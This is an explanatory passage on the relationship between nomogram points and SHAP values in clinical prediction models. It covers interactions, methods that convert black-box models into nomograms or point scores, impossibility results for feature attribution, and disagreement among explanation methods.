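As before, A and B are independent and half the population has each. A patient with both has a SHAP value of 1.25 for A. A patient with A but not B has log-odds of −2. The average log-odds are −1.5 across all patients, −0.5 among patients with A, and −2.5 among patients without B. For this patient, A adds 1 if it comes first (from −1.5 to −0.5) and 0.5 if it comes second (from −2.5 to −2), so its SHAP value is the average, 0.75.

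| Patient has | Log-odds | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A only | −2 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| B only | −2 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| Neither | −3 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

A nomogram's ruler for A would have to give all patients with A the same number of points, but their SHAP values for A are 1.25 or 0.75, depending on B. Adding the same constant to both values cannot make them equal.

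Bordt and von Luxburg give a formula for how SHAP splits interactions among predictors. Each predictor gets its own average effect, half of each interaction with one other predictor, a third of each interaction among three predictors, and so on. In this model, the average effect of having A is 1. The remaining interaction is 0.5 for patients with both predictors or neither, and −0.5 for patients with only one. Half of it goes to A, so A's SHAP value is 1.25 for patients with both predictors and 0.75 for patients with only A.

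SHAP interaction values, an extension of SHAP, show the interaction between two predictors separately instead of dividing it between them. For the patient with both predictors, they would be 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for the combination. This is closer to a nomogram with an extra ruler for the interaction. Van Belle and Van Calster's contribution chart also gives each interaction its own bar.

One patient's ordinary SHAP values do not show whether the model contains an interaction. The additive model −4 + 2.5A + 2.5B has the same base value as the interaction model, −1.5. For the patient with both predictors, both models give log-odds of 1 and a SHAP value of 1.25 for each predictor, so the two waterfall plots would be identical. But without B, this patient's log-odds would be −1.5 in the additive model and −2 in the interaction model.

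### Vertical scatter

Interactions do become visible in a SHAP dependence plot of many patients. If the model is additive, all patients with the same value of a predictor are at the same height. In the A-and-B model, patients with A are at two heights, 0.5 apart. With more predictors and interactions, the dots spread into a vertical band.

The trees in Mayer's second insurance model have up to two forks in a row, but Mayer did not allow the accident date or the worker's sex to interact with any other predictor. The SHAP values for these two predictors still followed the partial dependence plot exactly, while those for the other predictors were scattered.

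Faint scatter can also come from sampling error in Kernel SHAP if other predictors have complicated interactions. As the x₁ + x₂ example shows, conditional SHAP values can scatter even when the model is additive.

Even when a band rises from left to right, the predicted risk can fall as the predictor increases. Using a model of heart disease, Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. But when they changed only that one patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. This can happen because the plot shows only the SHAP values for age, and changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other predictors. In the same group, the SHAP values for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it.

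The A-and-B model has a milder version of this problem. If a patient with A also develops B, the log-odds rise by 3, from −2 to 1, but the SHAP value of B rises by only 2.5. The SHAP value of A rises by the other 0.5. A dependence plot for B would therefore understate the change for this patient. For a patient without A, it would overstate the change, showing a rise of 1.5 when the log-odds rise by only 1.

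Günther and colleagues suggest adding two lines to the plot to show the largest and smallest change in the prediction across the group when each patient's age is varied. If the lines are far apart, the plot doesn't reliably show how a different age would change a patient's prediction. They also prove that the scatter limits how far the model can be from an additive one. Suppose a model has three predictors, and each one's SHAP values vary with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 log-odds among patients with the same value of that predictor. Some additive model then matches the original with a typical error of at most 0.3 log-odds. This limit grows with the number of predictors, so the same scatter allows a larger error in a model with thirty.

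Researchers can also use SHAP values to look for interactions that a regression model lacks. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, did this for a Cox model of falls and related injuries, with data on 245,614 patients in Scotland. They trained a random forest for survival data, divided patients into groups, for example at age 65, and tested whether the SHAP values of other predictors differed between groups. This suggested 221 interactions. Adding them to the Cox model raised its C-index, a measure of discrimination like the AUC, from 0.805 to 0.811 on patients held back for testing.

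The improvement suggests that at least some of the interactions were real, but a difference in SHAP values between groups does not prove an interaction. If older patients have had more strokes, the SHAP values for stroke will differ between age groups even in an additive model. A stricter test would compare these values in older and younger patients with the same history of stroke, which means looking for vertical scatter.

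### Points and SHAP values side by side

The table assumes an ordinary nomogram and interventional SHAP values on the log-odds scale.

| | Nomogram points | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point | The predictor's lowest contribution in the plotted range | The predictor's average contribution, if the model is additive |
| Unit | One hundredth of the widest ruler | Log-odds |
| Scope | All patients within the plotted ranges | One patient; plots can combine many |
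| Risk by hand | Yes, for any new patient within those ranges | Only after software has computed the patient's values, unless the model is simple |
| Interactions | Extra rulers | Split equally among the predictors involved |

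## Can a nomogram be made for a model that is not additive?

Yes, but the result is either a much larger chart or a different model. An ordinary nomogram gives each value of a predictor a fixed number of points, but in a model with interactions, the effect of that value depends on other predictors. Developers can instead list the prediction for every possible combination of predictor values, approximate the model with simpler terms, turn its SHAP values into a score, or fit a new additive model. The complete list keeps every prediction of the original model. An approximation keeps them all only if it leaves nothing out, but it stays close to the original if the omitted part is small. SHAP-based scores and new additive models make their own predictions, so they need separate validation even if researchers have tested the original thoroughly.

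### Listing every case

Sufriyana and Su (2025) present *rmlnomogram*, an R package that draws a nomogram for any type of model. The developer creates a table with every combination of predictor values, runs the model on each row and passes the predictions, with SHAP values if wanted, to the package. Sufriyana and Su intend the nomograms mainly for places where computers, phones or internet connections are unreliable.

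The full chart has three panels side by side, with one row for each combination of predictor values. The left panel shows these values as coloured tiles, cyan for yes and red for no, starting with the predictor that has the largest maximum SHAP value. The middle panel shows the predicted probability, with a dotted line at the decision threshold. The right panel shows the SHAP values, with a separate coloured line for each predictor. The reader finds the row that matches the patient and reads across.

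This is a lookup table, so there are no points to add. It can represent interactions because every combination of predictor values has its own row, and the predictions are exact apart from any rounding of a numerical predictor. But readers have to compare many rows to see the effect of one predictor. The SHAP panel helps a little, although its values apply only to the prediction in the same row.

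The size of the table limits this method. The number of rows is the product of the number of values each predictor can take, so four yes-or-no predictors and one with 200 values make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 200 = 3,200 rows. Sufriyana and Su allow at most 3,200 rows for charts with probabilities, which can have up to five predictors, at most one of them numerical.

Even the invented three-predictor model, which has only two numerical predictors, is too big for a table. With age in whole years and pressure in whole mmHg, the table would need 41 × 81 × 2 = 6,642 rows. Splitting pressure into two groups would reduce this to 164 rows, but the developer would have to refit the model to the grouped data, and its predictions would change.

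A chart that shows only a yes-or-no prediction can have up to 15 predictors, because the package merges rows that lead to the same answer. For example, doctors might treat patients whose risk is at least 30% according to the invented decision tree. The tree uses whether the patient is 65 or over, has diabetes and has a blood pressure of 140 or above, which gives eight combinations.

For the "treat" panel, the algorithm starts with age, the predictor with the largest maximum SHAP value. Being 65 or over is not enough on its own to recommend treatment, because older patients without diabetes have a risk of only 25%, so the algorithm adds diabetes. Older patients with diabetes all have a risk of 45%, whatever their blood pressure, so the panel needs only one entry for them instead of two.

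For the "do not treat" panel, the algorithm starts with pressure, which has the smallest maximum SHAP value. Pressure and diabetes together rule out treatment for everyone without diabetes, so two entries replace four. Younger patients with diabetes still need two entries, one for each pressure group. The chart has five entries instead of eight. Starting the second panel with diabetes would have reduced the total to three, so the algorithm does not always find the shortest chart.

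Sufriyana and Su demonstrate the package on car data from a 1974 magazine. A random forest predicts whether a car has a manual transmission from its number of cylinders, engine type and quarter-mile time. They code these as four yes-or-no predictors, which gives 16 combinations. Four of these describe a car with both six and eight cylinders, because the code does not exclude impossible combinations. The demonstration shows that the software works, but it does not test whether a doctor could find the right row quickly and without mistakes.

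### Approximating the model with small terms

Some machine-learning models are additive. A naive Bayes classifier treats the predictors as independent among patients with the outcome and among patients without it, so its log-odds are a sum of one term per predictor. An ordinary nomogram can show them exactly.

Support vector machines are harder to show in a nomogram. They use a formula called a kernel to measure how similar a new patient is to patients in the training data, then add up the weighted similarities. The total determines the predicted class, and a further step converts the total to a risk. Jakulin and colleagues drew nomograms for these models in 2005, but only for kernels that split into terms that each involve one or two predictors.

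Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) wanted to explain existing models without changing the kernel. In *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, they expand the formula into terms for single predictors, terms for pairs, and a remainder for everything involving three or more. Their chart leaves out the remainder and shows the other terms with the same kind of colour bars and rectangles as Van Belle and Van Calster's chart. Linear kernels and polynomial kernels of degree two have no remainder, so the chart is exact for them.

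For other kernels, they insist on checking the approximation before anyone interprets the chart. One plot compares the model's total for each patient with and without the remainder. Another compares the range of the remainder with the ranges of the terms on the chart. The results varied enormously, as the agreement on the training data shows:

| Data | Kernel | Cases classified the same way without the remainder |
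|---|---|---|
| Two circles (artificial) | Radial, narrow | 41% |
| Checkerboard (artificial) | Radial | 56% |
| Checkerboard (artificial) | Polynomial, degree four | 99% |
| Iris flowers | Radial | 98% |
| Diabetes in Pima women | Radial | 100% |

With a radial kernel, only nearby cases count as similar, and the kernel's width sets how near they have to be. For the two circles, a model with a much wider kernel classified every case correctly, as the narrow one had, and its chart approximated it well. A developer with several equally accurate models can therefore choose one that can be drawn as a nomogram. Using a wider kernel did not work for the checkerboard or for another artificial data set shaped like a Swiss roll, where only a narrow kernel performed well.

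In the diabetes example, the model and its approximation both classified 78% of the women correctly, but the interactions on the chart were so faint that seven colour bars carried nearly all the information. An additive model might have done just as well, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

The number of rectangles grows quickly, from 21 pairs for seven predictors to 190 for twenty. The rectangles can also be hard to interpret. In a model of creditworthiness, Van Belle and colleagues compare two applicants who differ only in loan length, 35 or 50 months. The longer loan lowers the contribution of loan length by 0.84 but raises two interaction terms by 0.73 and 0.89. That applicant therefore looks more creditworthy overall, but less creditworthy from the bar for loan length alone.

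They also drew an ordinary nomogram for a logistic regression in which all three predictors of creditworthiness interacted. It needed a separate entry for each combination of categories. With enough interactions, a nomogram therefore becomes a lookup table, in which the reader finds a single number of points and has nothing to add.

### Keeping the curves but refitting the weights

PRiSM, the method in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, works with any model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each predictor, it computes a partial dependence curve on the log-odds scale, relative to the overall average. For pairs of predictors, it computes a surface in the same way and subtracts the two predictors' separate effects. It leaves out interactions among three or more predictors.

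It then fits a lasso regression to the patients' actual outcomes, using these curves and surfaces as inputs. The regression drops some terms and changes the weight of others, so the nomogram keeps the shapes that the original model learned but not its predictions.

The study tested PRiSM on 50,356 heart transplants in the United States, with death within a year as the outcome. The models were trained on transplants from 2000 to 2016, and the nomograms were tested on 9,255 transplants from 2020 to 2022. IMPACT, one of the five original models, is a published risk score.

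| Original model | AUC of original | AUC of nomogram | Terms in nomogram | Of which pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 | 26 | 7 |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 30 | 10 |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 22 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 21 | 0 |
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 | 9 | 0 |

All five nomograms met the study's target of keeping 90% of the original's AUC above 0.5. This target is lenient when the AUC is so low. Ignoring sampling error, the XGBoost nomogram's AUC could have dropped to 0.631 and still met the target. The actual losses were much smaller, and this is better evidence than meeting the target.

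The nomograms are new models. This is clear from IMPACT, whose nomogram had a higher AUC than the original, while an exact copy would have had the same AUC. The calibration also changed. The number of deaths was 64% of what IMPACT predicted and 86% of what its nomogram predicted.

A chart with 30 terms, ten of them surfaces, is still a lot to work through at the bedside. The study also tested versions with 5 to 11 terms and no pairs, but none met the target. Relearning the curves from the patients' outcomes allowed two of the five to meet it. The XGBoost version returned to an AUC of 0.646 with 11 terms, but only its choice of predictors still came from the original model.

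### Turning SHAP values into points

Meirman, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPoint*, turn a boosted-tree model into a point score in five steps:

1. Train the model on all the predictors.
2. Compute SHAP values and keep the predictors with the largest mean absolute values. The developer can add columns of random numbers, and the selection stops if one of them makes the list.
3. For each remaining predictor, fit a small decision tree that estimates the SHAP value from the predictor's own value. The leaves of this tree become the bands of the score.
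4. Take the average SHAP value in each band and subtract the average in the predictor's lowest band.
5. Rescale the results for all predictors together and convert them to whole numbers.

The fourth step is the same shift that converts SHAP values to nomogram points in an additive model, except that it uses averages. Here is the score for cardiovascular disease that Meirman and colleagues made from 70,000 public records:

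| Predictor | Bands and points |
|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | up to 118: 0; 119 to 129: 2; 130 to 134: 5; 135 or above: 10 |
| Age (years) | up to 42.5: 0; up to 54.4: 3; up to 60.8: 4; above 60.8: 6 |
| Cholesterol | normal: 0; above normal: 1; well above normal: 4 |

A 70-year-old with a pressure of 150 and normal cholesterol gets 16 of the 20 possible points. The score is easy to use, but it changes abruptly at its cutoffs. An increase in pressure from 134 to 135 adds 5 points, almost as much as going from the youngest age band to the oldest. The score's AUC was 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the full XGBoost model with 11 predictors.

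### What the averages lose

If the model is additive, the only losses come from banding, rounding and leaving out predictors. If it has interactions, patients with the same value of a predictor can have different SHAP values for it, and a score replaces these with their average. In the earlier model with log-odds of −3 + A + B + 2AB, A's SHAP value in patients with A is 1.25 or 0.75, depending on B. A score would use the averages, which are 1 for patients with A and −1 for patients without it.

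| Patient has | Risk in the model | Risk from the averaged SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| A or B only | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Neither | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The averaged version underestimates the risk for patients with both predictors by 11 percentage points, but it ranks patients in the same order as the model, so the AUC would be identical. Researchers who report only the AUC could therefore miss this problem, but a calibration plot would show it. With more predictors, the ranking can also change. Meirman and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not fully represent complex interactions.

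SHAPoint was compared with three other ways of making scores on six public data sets. FasterRisk, which searches directly for a good score with whole-number points, did better than SHAPoint on some data sets and worse on others. With three predictors in four bands each, SHAPoint's AUC for cardiovascular disease was 0.789, against 0.745 for a FasterRisk score of similar size. For deaths in intensive care, FasterRisk had the higher AUC, 0.798 against 0.780, but SHAPoint did better when both scores were larger. SHAPoint's results were nearly the same as those of ShapleyVIC, which checks the importance of predictors across many good models, and AutoScore-Survival, which makes scores for survival data. SHAPoint's clearest advantage was speed. It took 5 seconds to make one of the larger cardiovascular scores, compared with 265 for FasterRisk.

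Ordinary logistic regression is a harder test for SHAPoint. On the intensive care data with ten predictors, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.868 and SHAPoint had 0.845. SHAPoint had a much higher area under the precision–recall curve (0.353 against 0.181), which reflects how many of the patients flagged as high-risk really have the outcome. But 0.181 is oddly low for the model with the higher AUC, and it would be worth checking how Meirman and colleagues calculated it.

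### Other scores from SHAP values

*Machine Learning–Based Explainable Automated Nonlinear Computation Scoring System for Health Score* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits of the bands at the five places where a predictor's SHAP plot changes slope most sharply. The score predicts stroke after surgery and had an AUC of 0.784 at a second hospital, practically the same as the boosted-tree model it is based on (0.782). But only 10 of the 404 patients there had a stroke, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.694 to 0.871. The average prothrombin time, a measure of blood clotting, was 103.6 at the first hospital and 12.0 at the second, which suggests that the two hospitals used different units.

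The score has 29 predictors and gives points to two decimal places, so few people would want to add it up by hand. Oh and colleagues show a low-risk patient with 1,379.16 points and a high-risk patient with 1,517.29. Type of surgery accounts for 100 points of the 138-point difference. Most of the other predictors give each patient about 50 points, which raises both totals without helping to tell the patients apart.

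A score can also preserve most of the original model's ranking of patients. *A machine learning–based triage system* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a seven-predictor score for a group of rare, often fatal blood diseases in children and young adults, and the score's rank correlation with the original model was 0.963. In the 62 patients held out for validation, the estimated risk of death within six months was 71.1% in the high-risk group and 4.3% in the low-risk group. In 35 patients who enrolled later, the figures were 42.9% and zero. The score still separated the groups, but a risk of 71% would have been much too high for the newer high-risk patients.

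Simplifying a model sometimes causes a larger drop in AUC. *Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.883 for a score with five predictors and 0.933 for the full random forest. Hungry bone syndrome is a severe fall in blood calcium after surgery on the parathyroid glands.

*JAK-centric explainable few-shot gene-expression diagnosis framework for alopecia via MultiPLIER priors* describes a chart that looks more like a nomogram. It rescales the SHAP contributions of four genes to between 0 and 100 points and converts the total to a risk. If the genes interact in the model, the same activity of a gene can receive different points in different patients, so a fixed scale for each gene could show only the average points for each level of activity.

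### Importance is not a coefficient

Some scores use mean absolute SHAP values as weights, which is a more serious mistake than averaging within bands. In *Early identification of high-risk individuals for mortality after lung transplantation*, each predictor's weight is its share of the total mean absolute SHAP value. The score is the sum of each weight multiplied by the patient's value for that predictor.

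For the invented model, this method would give weights of 0.48 for age, 0.29 for diabetes and 0.24 for pressure. These are practically the same as the mean absolute SHAP values, which add up to about 1. Having diabetes would add 0.29 to the score, about as much as an extra 1.2 mmHg of pressure, whereas in the model itself it is worth 45 mmHg. A mean absolute SHAP value already includes how much the predictor varies between patients, so multiplying it by a value in the original unit makes no sense. Standardising the predictors first would largely fix this for straight-line effects, but the weights would still lack a sign, since a protective predictor also has a positive mean absolute SHAP value.

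*Predicting Long‐Term Depression Progression in Parkinson's Disease* avoids both problems by splitting each predictor at its median and using correlations to decide which predictors are protective. However, patients just above and just below a median get different points, and patients on the same side get the same points no matter how far apart their values are. A predictor that is harmful at both extremes can be scored as harmful at only one of them.

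*An interpretable LightGBM model for predicting coronary heart disease* starts with SHAP-based weights and adjusts them using expert opinion. After the adjustment, body mass index has a weight of 0.35 and diabetes has a weight of 0.07. The score then depends partly on the experts' judgment, so evidence about the original model's accuracy does not apply to it.

### Fitting an additive model from the start

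A developer who wants a nomogram can also choose a model that fits on one, such as a generalized additive model, whose curves can be shown as rulers. Explainable boosting machines are a newer kind of generalized additive model, developed at Microsoft Research. They build their curves from many small trees that each use a single predictor, and they can add terms for selected pairs of predictors. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes them as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, and as able to explain every prediction exactly.

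If a predictor's curve goes up and down several times, its scale on the nomogram has to fold back on itself repeatedly. A plot of the curve or a table of points is easier to read than that scale.

Pair terms bring another complication. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that once a generalized additive model contains interactions, there is more than one way to divide it into terms. The A-and-B model can be written as −3 + A + B + 2AB, where having A adds 1 on its own. It can also be written with terms that average zero:

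log-odds = −1.5 ± 1 (for A) ± 1 (for B) ± 0.5 (for the pair)

In the second version, the sign for A or B is plus if the patient has it, and the sign for the pair is plus if the patient has both or neither. A's own term now changes by 2, from −1 to 1. Both versions give every patient the same risk, but A's ruler is twice as long in the second. A chart with pair terms therefore needs a stated rule for dividing them. Van Belle and colleagues had the same difficulty, and warn that a large single term and a large pair term may cancel out.

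The heart transplant study shows how much accuracy additive models can achieve. It fitted four of them to the same 22 predictors as XGBoost, which had an AUC of 0.646 in the later patients:

| Additive model | AUC | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.647 | 42, including 20 pairs |
| Generalized additive model with smooth curves | 0.645 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 22 |
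| Neural additive model (one small neural network per predictor) | 0.615 | 22 |

The smooth-curve model had no interactions but did as well as XGBoost. Logistic regression did clearly worse because it lacked curves. In this case, a developer could have drawn a nomogram with 22 rulers and lost almost no discrimination. However, none of the models predicted death very well, and interactions might help more in a data set with stronger signals.

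Other recent studies mostly compare black-box models with logistic regression, the simplest additive model. *Machine learning model for predicting improvement in left ventricular systolic function* tested its models on 1,312 outside patients with heart failure, where XGBoost had an AUC of 0.702 and logistic regression 0.696. In *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients*, both reached 0.728 in outside patients, although XGBoost had done much better on the training data, with 0.819. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, a study of gastric cancer with only five predictors, compared ten methods, and logistic regression came first. Its AUC was 0.830 in outside patients, compared with 0.792 for XGBoost.

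In *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients*, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.92 in external validation, compared with 0.862 for logistic regression. This comparison doesn't show whether XGBoost did better because it modelled interactions or only because it modelled nonlinear effects. Fitting a generalized additive model as well would have helped to answer that. If its AUC had also been close to 0.92, the developers could have drawn it as a nomogram.

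## Does a large SHAP value or a long ruler mean that the predictor matters?

That depends on what "matters" means. The example patient's systolic pressure of 150 has a SHAP value of 0.30 and gets 41.7 points on the nomogram. A doctor could take this as evidence about the model (entering a different pressure would change the predicted risk), the data (blood pressure helps to predict who will develop the condition) or the disease (lowering this patient's pressure would make the patient safer). Each of these claims needs different evidence. A nomogram shows exactly how the predicted risk changes with the pressure entered, and SHAP values sometimes do, but neither can establish the other two claims.

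### Would a different input change the prediction?

For an additive model, this question has an exact answer, because a given move along one ruler of its nomogram changes the log-odds by the same amount in every patient.

A single SHAP value contains less information than a ruler. It gives the distance from the average, not the direction in which the prediction would move. A 55-year-old in the invented population has a SHAP value of −0.30 for age, but a higher age would still raise the predicted risk. For a straight-line effect, the reader can recover the slope by dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the mean age: −0.30 / −5 = 0.06 per year. For a curve, this does not work. Suppose half the reference population is 50 years old and half is 70, and the patient is 70:

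| Curve for age | Log-odds at 50 | At 65 | At 70 | SHAP value at 70 | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| Rises, then stays flat from 65 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises, then falls from 65 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

The SHAP value is the same in all three models, although an extra year has a different effect in each.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every explanation method, including interventional SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and whose value for each predictor in an additive model depends only on that predictor's term. It also assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend sharply at values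 away from the patient's, and that some reference patients lie outside the range of values in question.

Under these conditions, for any two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as risk rising or falling with age, there are two models that behave in those ways and give the patient the same SHAP value. A rule that uses only the SHAP value therefore cannot distinguish between them. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing.

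This is a worst-case result about what we can conclude with certainty from a SHAP value. It doesn't measure how often people go wrong with typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for one family of simple curves with a random coefficient. In that family, the SHAP value and the slope had opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

The theorem applies to additive models with flexible curves, though not to linear models. The models in the proof are sums of one bent curve per predictor, like those in the table. This does not contradict the recovery theorem for additive models, because recovering a curve takes the SHAP values of many patients, and one patient gives only one point on it. A nomogram shows the whole curve. For the last model in the table, the age ruler would fold back at 65, showing the reader that the risk falls after that age.

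Bilodeau and colleagues then trained small neural networks on five tabular data sets, none of them about patients. They moved each predictor by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked how well the SHAP values predicted the change in output. In almost all the tests, the SHAP values did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better.

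One of the two tests is weaker evidence against SHAP values than it seems. In that test, a high SHAP value counted as a sign that increasing the predictor would raise the output. This rule fails even for a linear model, where people above and below the mean have SHAP values of opposite sign. The test therefore shows that this is a bad way to read SHAP values, but people do read them this way. The other test was whether large SHAP values belonged to the predictors that the output was most sensitive to. A linear model would have done better than chance on this test, so the poor result is harder to dismiss.

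Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with different inputs. Checking many predictors in combination can take thousands of runs, but a doctor who wants to know how a pressure of 130 would change the prediction only has to type 130 into the calculator.

### What a plot of many patients can suggest

Plotting the SHAP values of many patients gives a better picture, but it can lead to other mistakes. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model of chronic heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. On the plot, most patients of about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar SHAP values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

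The two conclusions about a higher age are safe only if the model is additive. In one example, the 50 patients most similar to the patient in question included people of almost the same age whose SHAP values for age had opposite signs.

Günther and colleagues propose that model suppliers also provide an "explanation card". It shows the patient's SHAP values next to those of similar patients, along with the lines for the largest and smallest change in prediction and a plain-language summary of which conclusions are safe. Similar SHAP values across the group are useful because they limit how much the prediction can vary. If a model has ten predictors and each one's SHAP value stays within 0.05 log-odds of the patient's across the group, every prediction in the group is within 0.5 log-odds of the patient's.

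They also made a card for counterfactual explanations, which give a change in the inputs that would reverse a decision. In their example, a rejected loan applicant would need savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and saving more than 100 would do no harm. An applicant would naturally assume that saving more is safe, but a complex model does not guarantee it.

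A doctor could not see the problem with a bad plot from the SHAP values alone. A card can include a warning about it, but cannot make the plot informative.

### A decisive predictor with a SHAP value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize SHAP values on different grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sets of predictor values that guarantee the prediction and include no unnecessary values. They call a predictor relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They expect irrelevant predictors to have a SHAP value of zero and relevant ones to have a nonzero value.

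Their simplest counterexample works like a rule that uses one blood test for men and another for women. If a man is negative on the men's test and positive on the women's test, the rule outputs 0, and his sex and the men's test result guarantee that output. The women's test is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 0.125. For a man who is positive on both tests, the SHAP value for sex is zero, even though sex determines which test the rule uses.

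The zero in that example is easy to defend, because changing the man's sex alone would not change the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more troubling case. Their model has two independent yes-or-no predictors, each present in half the population, and these outputs:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 1 |
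| A absent | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The patient has both A and B. As long as A is present, B makes no difference to the model's output, so only a change in A could alter it. Yet A's SHAP value is 0 and B's is 0.25.

The average output is 0.75 when neither A nor B is known, 1 when only A is known, 1.25 when only B is known and 1 when both are known. A adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its two contributions cancel out. B adds 0.5 if it comes first, because it has a large effect on the output for the half of the population without A.

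Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a model with two continuous predictors and no abrupt jumps. The decisive predictor still has a SHAP value of 0 while the other has 0.5, so the problem can occur without the jumps seen in the small model.

The value is exactly zero only because of the numbers in this example. If 20% of the population had B instead of 50%, A would get 0.15 and B would get 0.40. The order would still mislead anyone who wants to know which predictor could change this patient's output.

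### Is the definition wrong, or the question?

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. They propose a different value function, which is 1 if the known predictors guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the example above, A would then get 1 and B would get 0, as one would want.

Their alternative has a serious drawback for risk models. In the invented logistic regression, every predictor changes the log-odds a little, so all three values are needed to guarantee the exact prediction. Age, diabetes and pressure would therefore each get one third, for every patient. To avoid this, the user has to choose how large a change in the output counts as a change, and the explanation depends on that choice.

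Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of values on ten tabular data sets and scored the overlap between their rankings, with 1 meaning full agreement. The average score ranged from under 0.1 to 0.84. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is hard to reconcile with the 0.84. A low overlap shows that the two methods measure different things, but it cannot show which one is more useful.

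Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because each is correct for its own value function and reference population. On this view, A's value of zero correctly describes averages over a population, and it is a mistake to read it as describing what would change this patient's output.

This reply is correct, but it leaves most users of SHAP charts without the answer they are looking for. They want to know what would change the output, and they will read the chart that way because they have never read the definition. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude, more practically, that one should first state the question precisely and then choose a method that answers it.

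### How often do explanation methods disagree?

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen this happen. Most cared about which predictors ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the values themselves, since different methods use different units.

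Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network with seven predictors of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the predictors in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). Disagreement was generally stronger in a credit data set with 20 predictors. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

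More recently, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP's and LIME's overall rankings of the predictors in a credit risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten predictors but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.43. LIME's top predictor, home ownership, ranked eleventh by SHAP value. With only eight shared predictors, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

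Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the invented model, a gradient gives 0.06 for the age of a 55-year-old and SHAP gives −0.30, and both are correct. But software can also rank predictors in the wrong order when the definition is the same. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP program with exact Shapley values in 3,200 cases, and the two ranked all the predictors in the same order in only 113.

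Practitioners have no good way to resolve conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on, participants favoured Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. When asked how they resolve such conflicts in their own work, 86% gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they did not know.

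### Does the predictor carry information about the outcome?

A predictor can have a SHAP value of zero for every patient and no ruler, and still be informative. This happens when another predictor contains the same information.

Suppose two blood tests have a correlation of 0.9, and a linear regression uses both to predict a third measurement. All three are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the coefficients depend on each test's own correlation with the outcome:

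| Correlation with outcome, test 1 | Correlation with outcome, test 2 | Coefficient, test 1 | Coefficient, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.11 |

In the first row, test 2 is almost as informative as test 1, but its coefficient and interventional SHAP value are both zero because it adds nothing once test 1 is known. Without test 1 in the model, the coefficient for test 2 would be 0.45. In the second row, the correlations are slightly different and both tests contribute to the prediction. In the third, test 2 has a negative coefficient, so its ruler would run backwards even though higher results are associated with higher outcomes.

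The differences between the rows are small enough to arise by chance in a modest sample. A nomogram based on one hospital's data could therefore have a long ruler for test 1 and none for test 2, while a nomogram from another hospital has rulers of similar length for both.

Conditional SHAP values would give test 2 some of the credit in the first row, but they would not show that the model ignores it.

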